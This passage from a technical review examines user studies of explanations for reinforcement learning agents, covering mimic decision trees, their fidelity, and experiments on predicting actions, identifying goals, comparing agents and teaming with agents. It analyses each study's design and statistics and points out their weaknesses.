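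The results for programming experience are similar. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience with computer science. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that low experience shifted the score in favour of the modified text, by 2.16 relative to the tree (p < 0.001) and by 1.44 relative to the program (p < 0.05). If these shifts should be subtracted from the tree's and the program's leads over the modified text (2.52 and 1.41), then among people with little experience the tree's lead shrinks to 0.36 and the program's disappears.

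On that reading, about a fifth of the sample got most of the tree's benefit. This is an inference, because the article doesn't print the full regression, but it fits the researchers' summary that text became less helpful relative to trees and programs as experience increased. It would also matter a good deal in practice, since explanations for non-experts are supposed to serve the people with the least experience.

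Participants rated their own experience on a four-point scale, which Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing with a short competency quiz. Tambwekar and Gombolay also asked participants whether they preferred to learn from pictures or words. This preference had no significant effect on predictions or ratings.

### Preferring one format and predicting better with another

Participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) and the program (p < 0.001), even though they predicted the car's actions less well with it. They also found the tree and both kinds of text easier to use than the program (p < 0.001). Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

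Tambwekar and Gombolay summarise this as a preference for text over trees, which is a little broader than the results. Participants reportedly preferred only the modified text to the tree, and only in perceived usefulness. The reported tests do not show that the text was easier to use than the tree.

The survey questions are also ambiguous. The researchers adapted them from a questionnaire about online services by replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent". One statement is "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance". A participant could reasonably answer this about the car, the explanation or both.

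Still, the result is a good reason not to use ratings in place of a prediction test, because a researcher who had collected only ratings would have recommended the wrong format for this task. The modified text was supposed to be easier to understand than the basic text, and people did find it useful. But the tree's lead over the modified text was slightly larger than its lead over the basic text, so there is no sign that the rewriting improved predictions.

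Some participants' comments help explain the ratings. One called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them doubt their first choice. A participant who had the tree said it drew their attention to the other car that mattered most to the decision. More experienced participants were less inclined to rate text above the program. These are first impressions from a survey that took 18 minutes on average, and Tambwekar and Gombolay note that preferences might change as people get used to a format.

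Watching the car crash worsened people's attitude to the agent (p < 0.05), but did not significantly affect their prediction scores, the agent's perceived usefulness or ease of use, or their intention to use such an agent. One analysis suggested that the crash affected trust, but the data did not meet the test's assumptions, so the researchers draw no conclusion. They contrast their finding with a parallel study of explanations for single decisions, in which people who first saw the agent fail made less accurate decisions.

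### Timing people as they trace a policy

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) ran an earlier experiment on the Cart Pole task in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained soft trees directly on the task, without a network to imitate. They then converted each one into an ordinary tree by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at every question and only the most likely action in every leaf.

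Silva and colleagues had fifteen people each use three models: a tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. A rule list is a chain-shaped tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action and every "no" leads to the next question. For each model, participants saw five states and worked out what the policy would do. The researchers timed them and asked them to rate the model's interpretability and usability.

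People rated the tree and the rule list well above the network, and they finished faster with both (p < 0.0001 for every comparison). The test statistic for time was 26, and the maximum with 15 people and three models is 30, so the order of the times must have been much the same for nearly everyone.

Silva and colleagues used the ratings to judge interpretability and the times to judge efficiency. Neither measures whether the predictions were right, and a person can trace a tree quickly and still reach the wrong leaf. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people find small trees convenient, but it only weakly supports the claim that people predict more accurately with them.

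The network was also unusual because it had no hidden layer. It computed a weighted sum of the state's features for each action, and the researchers had reduced the weights to on-off values to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

The study in effect compares trees with linear formulas, so it is relevant to the LMUT, which has linear formulas in its leaves. If people struggled with a simplified sum over four features, a leaf with unsimplified weights is likely to slow them down too. But no participant used a tree with formulas in its leaves, so the size of the effect is unknown.

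Converting a soft tree into a readable one can also change what it does. These are the average rewards before and after conversion:

| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Tree | 500 | 499.5 |
| Cart Pole | Rule list | 500 | 414.4 |
| Lunar Lander | Tree | 97.9 | −88 |
| Lunar Lander | Rule list | 84.5 | −78.4 |

The readable Cart Pole tree earns almost exactly the same reward as the original, but the readable rule list earns 17% less, and neither readable Lunar Lander model still lands well. A person who traced the readable Lunar Lander tree perfectly would make many wrong predictions about the soft tree it came from. So a policy trained as a tree from the start can still have a fidelity problem if someone simplifies it for display.

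### Two papers and one questionnaire

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) report studies in which people read mimic models of agents that play Atari games. Both papers extend SILVER, a method that was limited to tasks with two actions and a few well-defined features.

In both papers, a neural network reduces the game screen to 16 numbers, which serve as features. The researchers then calculate each feature's Shapley value, which is its share of the credit for the agent's output. This value is the average change in the output when the feature is added to each possible combination of the others.

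Qian and Zhao use Shapley values to pick training examples for the mimic model. They sort the states into as many groups as there are actions, placing states with similar Shapley values together. For each pair of groups, they pick a state on the border and record the action the agent would take there. *Ms. Pac-Man* has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of groups, so the mimic model learns from 36 examples. ReShap does not use this selection step and trains on every state the agent visits in 1,000 episodes.

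The two human studies have the same design. Participants saw a tree that imitates a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent, together with the features of a state, and worked out which action the tree would choose. After four questions, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The first study had 30 participants, all with some training in reinforcement learning, and the second had 50. Both studies recorded accuracy and response time.

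Qian and colleagues list the feature values for the four questions:

| Question | Feature 2 | Feature 4 | Feature 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,909.615 | 2,007.798 | 15,111.683 |
| 2 | 6,187.522 | 765.015 | 6,892.513 |
| 3 | 4,254.228 | 1,093.875 | 24,553.357 |
| 4 | 8,804.404 | 0.000 | 21,856.025 |

They state that they based these questions on the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree in the ReShap paper, but nobody could answer the questions with that tree. Its first split tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and none of the questions gives a value for feature 13. The next two cut-offs on the path they describe are 1.97 and 20.08, while most values in the questions are in the thousands.

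The questions do fit the tree in the first paper. Qian and Zhao describe one path through it:

```
Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283?   yes
Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729?     yes
Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608?     yes  -> action 7
```

These are the same three features, and the cut-offs are the right size. Question 2 follows this path exactly, so its answer is action 7. The other three questions branch off at the top.

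So both papers almost certainly used the same questionnaire, written for the SILVER tree. It is unclear whether the 30 people in the first study are among the 50 in the second. Either way, the second study isn't independent evidence and doesn't test whether people can read ReShap's trees.

Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and trust ratings but state no averages in the text. Even a perfect result would be hard to interpret, because someone could answer all four questions correctly without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing from a ghost. Answering question 2 takes three numerical comparisons, such as noticing that 6,892.513 is less than 14,173.283, and both papers acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. Correct answers would therefore satisfy the narrowest sense of simulatability, which is being able to work out a single output.

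Qian and Zhao claim that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent's behaviour. To show an improvement, they would have needed a comparison group that saw a different explanation or none, but the study as described had only one condition. The trust ratings are also weak evidence, because four exercises in comparing numbers give a person little reason to trust or distrust how the tree plays.

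Qian and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe a tree's decisions in words. In their example, the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This is easier to read than a diagram, but it doesn't explain what the features mean. It also presents the tree's path as the agent's reason, though nobody had tested whether it was. The human study used only the tree, so it can't show whether the wording helps. The driving study is a reason for caution, because people in it rated simplified text as useful but predicted better with a diagram.

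### Predicting the tree and predicting the agent

Both Atari papers describe the task as predicting the agent's action, but they count an answer as correct if it matches the tree's action. When the two actions differ, a participant who correctly predicts the agent's action is marked wrong.

Suppose there are two actions, a person reads the tree correctly 90% of the time, and the tree agrees with the agent in 80% of states. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, four cases can occur:

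| | Tree agrees with the agent | Tree disagrees with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads the tree correctly | 72%, right about the agent | 18%, wrong |
| Person misreads the tree | 8%, wrong | 2%, right about the agent |

The person predicts the agent's action correctly 74% of the time, although the study would report an accuracy of 90%. The 74% includes 2 percentage points from cases where the tree gives the wrong action and the person misreads it, which produces a correct prediction because only one other action is available.

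In general, with r for the share of states where the person reads the tree correctly and a for action agreement,

```
accuracy about the agent = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)
```

This formula assumes that there are two actions and that the person's mistakes are independent of the tree's. If their mistakes never coincide, they affect 30% of states, and accuracy falls to 70%. If the person misreads the tree only where it is wrong, every misreading corrects an error, and accuracy rises to 90%. This could happen with an expert who replaces the tree's absurd answers with sensible ones. Accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 70% and 90%, and the reading and agreement scores together don't determine it.

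With more actions, the range is the same, but two mistakes cancel only if the person happens to predict the agent's action. If there are nine actions and a person who misreads is equally likely to pick any of the other eight, accuracy with independent mistakes drops from 74% to about 72%.

If a person reads the tree without error, their accuracy at predicting the agent equals the tree's action agreement with the agent on the same states. Qian and Zhao trained a tree on a DQN agent that plays the Atari game *Road Runner*, and the tree agreed with the agent in 54.7% of states. A perfect reader of that tree would score 100% in a study like theirs but mispredict the agent almost half the time. Comparing rewards would not reveal this problem, because this tree was one of those that scored slightly higher than their agents.

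Qian and colleagues report a similar conflict in Lunar Lander, where they compared a tree with logistic regression, a model that computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the most probable one:

| Mimic model of the DQN | Agreement with the agent | Share of the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

They treat reward as the primary measure and agreement as a secondary one, which is the right order for choosing a controller. But a perfect reader would predict this agent's actions more accurately with the tree than with logistic regression, by five percentage points. The difference would probably be larger for an ordinary reader, because logistic regression requires four weighted sums over eight features for each prediction.

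Scoring people against the tree also favours trees that are too small. Consider two invented trees for a task with two actions, again with independent mistakes:

| | Person matches the tree | Tree matches the agent | Person matches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 98% | 75% | 74% |
| Large tree | 85% | 95% | 81.5% |

Scoring people against the tree would favor the small tree, even though people predict the agent better with the large one. A tree can also grow so large that misreadings cause more errors than its closer agreement with the agent prevents. Finding the best size therefore requires measuring both how accurately people read the tree and how often the tree agrees with the agent.

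Fidelity should be measured on the model that people read, which may be a simplified version of the surrogate. Qian and colleagues cut the trees printed in the ReShap paper to depth three for legibility, but measured agreement and reward on the full trees. Suppose a person reads the printed tree correctly 90% of the time, the printed tree matches the full one in 90% of states, and the full tree matches the agent in 80%. If there are two actions and the errors are independent, the person predicts the agent's action correctly only 69% of the time.

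High accuracy can also be weak evidence that an explanation helps if the agent is easy to predict. In both of ReShap's Atari games, the agent trained with A2C took the same action in every recorded state, so its mimic tree is a single leaf that agrees with it perfectly. Anyone who knew this could predict the agent just as well without the tree. The driving study guards against this problem by asking people for predictions before they receive the explanation.

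Researchers can fix these problems with little extra work by recording both the tree's action and the agent's action for every question, then scoring each answer against both. The score against the tree's actions shows how well people read the tree, and the score against the agent's actions shows how well they predict the agent. If the agent score is much lower, comparing the two actions on each question will show how much of the gap comes from the tree's poor fidelity.

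### The missing experiment on Q-value error

None of these four studies varies the Q-value error of a mimic model and measures how well people predict the agent's actions. They therefore provide no direct evidence that lowering the error, for example from 0.5 to 0.2, would help a reader.

A mimic model can have a large Q-value error and still rank the actions correctly, or have a tiny error and rank them wrongly. Q-value error may therefore be a useful guide to how well readers can judge the reward the agent expects, but a poor guide to how well they can predict its actions. A study that asks participants only about actions would not detect this difference.

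A suitable experiment would use one agent and several trees of the same size and layout. Some trees would differ in Q-value error but agree with the agent equally often, and others would differ in agreement but have about the same error. Each participant would predict the agent's actions in clips of its play before and after reading one tree. They would also judge which of two situations has the higher expected reward according to the agent's Q-values. If Q-value error affects readers independently of agreement, the effect should be clearest in these judgements.

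The experiment would need far more than four questions per person. Distinguishing between the example trees' accuracies of 74% and 81.5% would take about 480 predictions per tree, by a standard calculation (80% power at the 5% significance level). That means 120 people answering four questions each, or 24 people answering twenty. The experiment would need more predictions than this in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Twenty questions would also cover more of the agent's behaviour, including some of the rare states where a tree and its agent are most likely to choose different actions.

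## User studies of finding goals, comparing agents and catching mistakes

A person who can predict an agent's next action may still not know what goal it is pursuing, whether another agent would do better, or when it is about to make a mistake. Researchers have tested people on all three, but the studies below used videos, heat maps, short texts produced from the agent, or the model itself printed in full as explanations, rather than mimic models. Qian and colleagues did show people a mimic model, but only asked them which action the tree would choose.

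The results therefore apply to surrogates only indirectly. In the most useful cases, people saw the real model. This avoids any fidelity problem, so if the explanation doesn't help, a surrogate with the same layout is unlikely to do better.

### The case for measuring performance

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation by what people can do with it. They complain that work on explaining reinforcement learning agents routinely leaves people out of its evaluations, and that studies that do include people often ask them only how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. These opinions can't show whether the explanation works for a given problem. Gyevnar and Towers recommend tasks with observable results, such as debugging an agent or working in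 a team with one. They would keep ratings as a complement, which seems sensible, since people may refuse to use an effective explanation they find unpleasant.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested one such task. Most earlier studies had asked people to predict the next action, but an agent learns to maximise its reward over a whole episode. Towers and colleagues therefore trained four DQN agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward:

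- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- Survive: +0.5 for each time step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a game state with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, in random order, and then rated each kind from 1 to 5.

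| Method | What the participant sees | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent's play from a similar state in its training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
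| SARFA | A heat map of what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The action description is the clearest example of an explanation that helps people predict an agent's actions but hardly helps them identify its goal. It states the agent's next action, so anyone who reads it would get full marks in a forward simulation test, but people who read it identified the goal hardly more often than they would have by guessing. Following one path through a perfectly faithful tree also gives the next action. The tree also includes the conditions on that path and the actions for other states, which may help a reader work out the goal. The study didn't test this, and a good score for predicting actions wouldn't show it.

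The reward summary had the second-highest accuracy and the lowest ratings on all three questions. Most of its advantage over guessing came from the "lose a life" agent, which people identified 50.5% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other three. It is the only agent whose rewards are negative, so people could recognize it by the minus sign.

A mimic model trained on Q-values could give readers the same clue, but only if its values are close to the agent's. Suppose the agent's Q-values for two actions are −3.0 and −3.1, and the mimic model overestimates both by 5. It still picks the same action as the agent, but the reader sees 2.0 and 1.9 and rules out the correct goal.

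Participants' own ratings predicted their accuracy poorly. They said they understood the action description almost as well as the video, but they were 24 percentage points less accurate with it. When they were "very confident" about an answer, they were right 60.3% of the time with the video and 20.8% with the action description, which is worse than guessing. With the heat map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suspect that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal differ from the parts networks use.

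Towers and colleagues would change several things if they repeated the study. Each method had only four questions, and some participants found the explanations or the task confusing. The agents also sometimes played badly for their own goals. Participants had to pass comprehension questions at the start, but there were no attention checks later, so people who answered at random may have stayed in the sample. Their answers would pull every method's accuracy towards 25%, so attentive users may have scored higher than 53.0% with the video.

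The study also had no control group that watched an ordinary clip of the agent. The most successful method is a video of real play, so participants may have recognised the goal just by watching. Towers had also helped develop the two most successful methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Choosing the better agent

Someone may have to choose between two agents that play the same game with different strategies and scores after seeing only a little of their play. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues studied what helps people make this choice. They trained three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents. One learned from the normal score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it.

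Each of the 133 participants watched a video summary of each agent, built around five moments from its play. For half of the participants, the moments were drawn at random from the recording, so common situations dominated. For the other half, an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked states with a large action gap and skipped any too similar to ones already picked. Half of each group also saw a saliency map as a green overlay on the screen.

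(An earlier version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compared the best action with the worst, much as VIPER does. Huber and colleagues abandoned this because their agents neglected some of the nine available actions, so the lowest Q-values might be arbitrary. VIPER's weights could suffer from the same problem in games with many actions.)

Participants first selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for irrelevant ones. Then, for each pair of agents, they chose the one they would want to play on their behalf and earned a small bonus if they picked the higher scorer, which random guessing would do half the time.

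| | Random states | Random states with saliency | Important states | Important states with saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for selecting objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction in the object task (1–5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Without saliency maps, picking important states raised the share of correct choices between agents from 54% to 70% (p = 0.014) and the object score from 1.50 to 2.50 (p = 0.008). With saliency maps, the object score rose even more, but the difference in choosing agents was not significant. In the object task, people were also more satisfied with the important states, so their ratings agreed with their performance.

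Saliency maps had no significant benefit on any measure. They came closest when people chose between agents after seeing random states (p = 0.062) and when people described strategies after seeing important states (p = 0.088). The maps may have done harm when people selected objects after seeing random states, since the score fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped, and got a p-value of 0.965 for this comparison. The same test in the opposite direction would give about 0.035, though one such result could easily be chance among so many tests.

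People also seem to have learned different things from the two components. Those who saw important states were better at naming an agent's goal, such as eating power pills. Those who saw saliency maps more often noticed that the agents attended mostly to the area around Pac-Man. Most participants never mentioned the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread attention as a sign of a good agent, although the agent had not yet learned what was important.

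In an earlier experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, 2019), people's mental-model scores were significantly higher than the control group's only when they had both saliency maps and bars showing the agent's expected rewards. According to Huber and colleagues, the same experiment found no clear evidence that saliency maps helped people predict the agent's actions.

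The video summaries show the agent's own play and the saliency maps come from its own network, so neither is a surrogate. But anyone who tests a surrogate on people also has to choose which states to show them. In this study that choice mattered more than the saliency maps, so a comparison of two surrogate trees could depend on whether the questions come from routine play or from states with large action gaps.

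Comparing agents through surrogates would add another risk, since the surrogates may not differ in the way the agents do. Green and Sheppard's two Cart Pole agents played equally well, but the trees that imitated one earned far more reward than those that imitated the other. Someone who watched only the trees play would wrongly conclude that one agent was much better.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

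The largest study of whether a readable model helps people catch its errors comes from supervised learning. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear formula.

The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature versions made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

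People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on average.

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't (p = 0.003 in the first experiment). The second experiment used prices closer to the national average and gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction.

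In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate how far the model moved them:

```
weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|
```

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.25. Weight of advice also didn't differ significantly between the simple visible formula and the complex hidden one. But the disadvantage in catching mistakes disappeared, perhaps because people had looked at each apartment properly before seeing any weights that might distract them.

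Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes less. The first is anchoring, where a person who simulates the model well writes down its inflated price and may then stay close to that number. Skill at forward simulation could therefore make mistakes harder to correct. The second is information overload, where people study the weights and overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, and those who saw the weights still corrected less. Warning people that the apartment was unusual made the difference statistically undetectable. Both results favour overload, though anchoring may have contributed earlier.

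These formulas are the models themselves, not surrogates, so low fidelity can't explain why people missed the mistakes. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none. The leaves of an LMUT contain the same kind of linear formula, and Lunar Lander also has eight features, so a leaf for that task could have the same effect on a reader.

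However, the participants were lay people making quick estimates with one formula, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that decision trees or expert users might give different results. Their work also shows that reading a model can reveal its faults, since they designed the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing the formula's large weight on bathrooms. An engineer with time to study a surrogate tree could similarly find faults in the agent, provided they are not just faults in the tree.

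### Working beside an agent

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations shown to people as they worked with an agent. In the game *Minecraft*, a person and an agent had to build a house together. The agent gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build. Depending on the version, the screen showed no explanation, a short phrase about the agent's current decision, or the agent's decision tree with the active path highlighted.

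In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game, and the researchers interrupted them every two minutes to ask questions. Both the phrase and the tree improved people's answers about how the agent made its decisions. Only the tree significantly improved their ability to predict the agent's behaviour (p < 0.05), including what it would do if its inputs changed.

In the second experiment, 30 other people played the game with the agent, and the researchers timed how long each team took to finish the house. The results depended on how fast the person could build alone:

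- The 13 slower players, whom Paleja and colleagues call novices, finished sooner with the phrase than with no explanation (p < 0.05). The tree gave them no such benefit, and they were slower with it than with the phrase (p < 0.05).
- The 17 faster players, the experts, took longer when they had an explanation (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the screen showed how the agent inferred their own actions as well as how it chose its actions (p < 0.05).

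Novices and experts both rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree. The tree was the best choice by these ratings and by the prediction test, but by building time the best choice was the phrase for novices and no explanation for experts.

The trees had only four leaves and a depth of two, but the one for the agent's actions changed between the five phases of the building work. Paleja and colleagues think that, for experts, the effort of paying attention to the explanation outweighed its benefit, since the agent already behaved much as experts expected. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the split into novices and experts came from a pattern in the data. Even the novices had at least 20 hours of experience with *Minecraft*.

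Paleja and colleagues call their hand-designed trees a "surrogate" for the trees that a learning algorithm would produce. Each tree was the policy that the agent followed, not a model that mimicked it. A player would have to pay the same attention to a mimic tree, which would also sometimes give the wrong action.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) later studied an agent with a learned policy in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They had 38 people play the cooking game *Overcooked* with an agent that first selects a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and then the movements to carry it out. The agent explained its behavior by announcing its current subtask in text or speech, so the explanations came from its own policy, not a surrogate. Players averaged 125 points without explanations and 114 with them, but the difference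 was not significant (p = 0.136). The study was so small that it could reliably detect only large effects.

Scores rose by 9.3 points per game with explanations and 4.6 without (p = 0.087), which Fernandes and Sardinha take as a hint that explanations help people adapt. But if each group's scores rose in a straight line around its average, the players with explanations would have been about 18 points behind in the first of the four games and still about 4 behind in the last. The explanations may just have distracted people at the start.

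Ratings also went in a different direction from those in the *Minecraft* study. Players who heard the announcements felt less of a bond with the agent (an average of 3.23 out of 7) than players who had no explanation (4.65). One player who read the announcements noticed that the agent would announce one thing and then do another. The policy chooses a subtask again at every time step, so an announcement could be accurate when it appeared but outdated a moment later. A mimic tree with perfect action agreement has the same limitation, because it gives only the action for the current state, and the player must still work out which state comes next.
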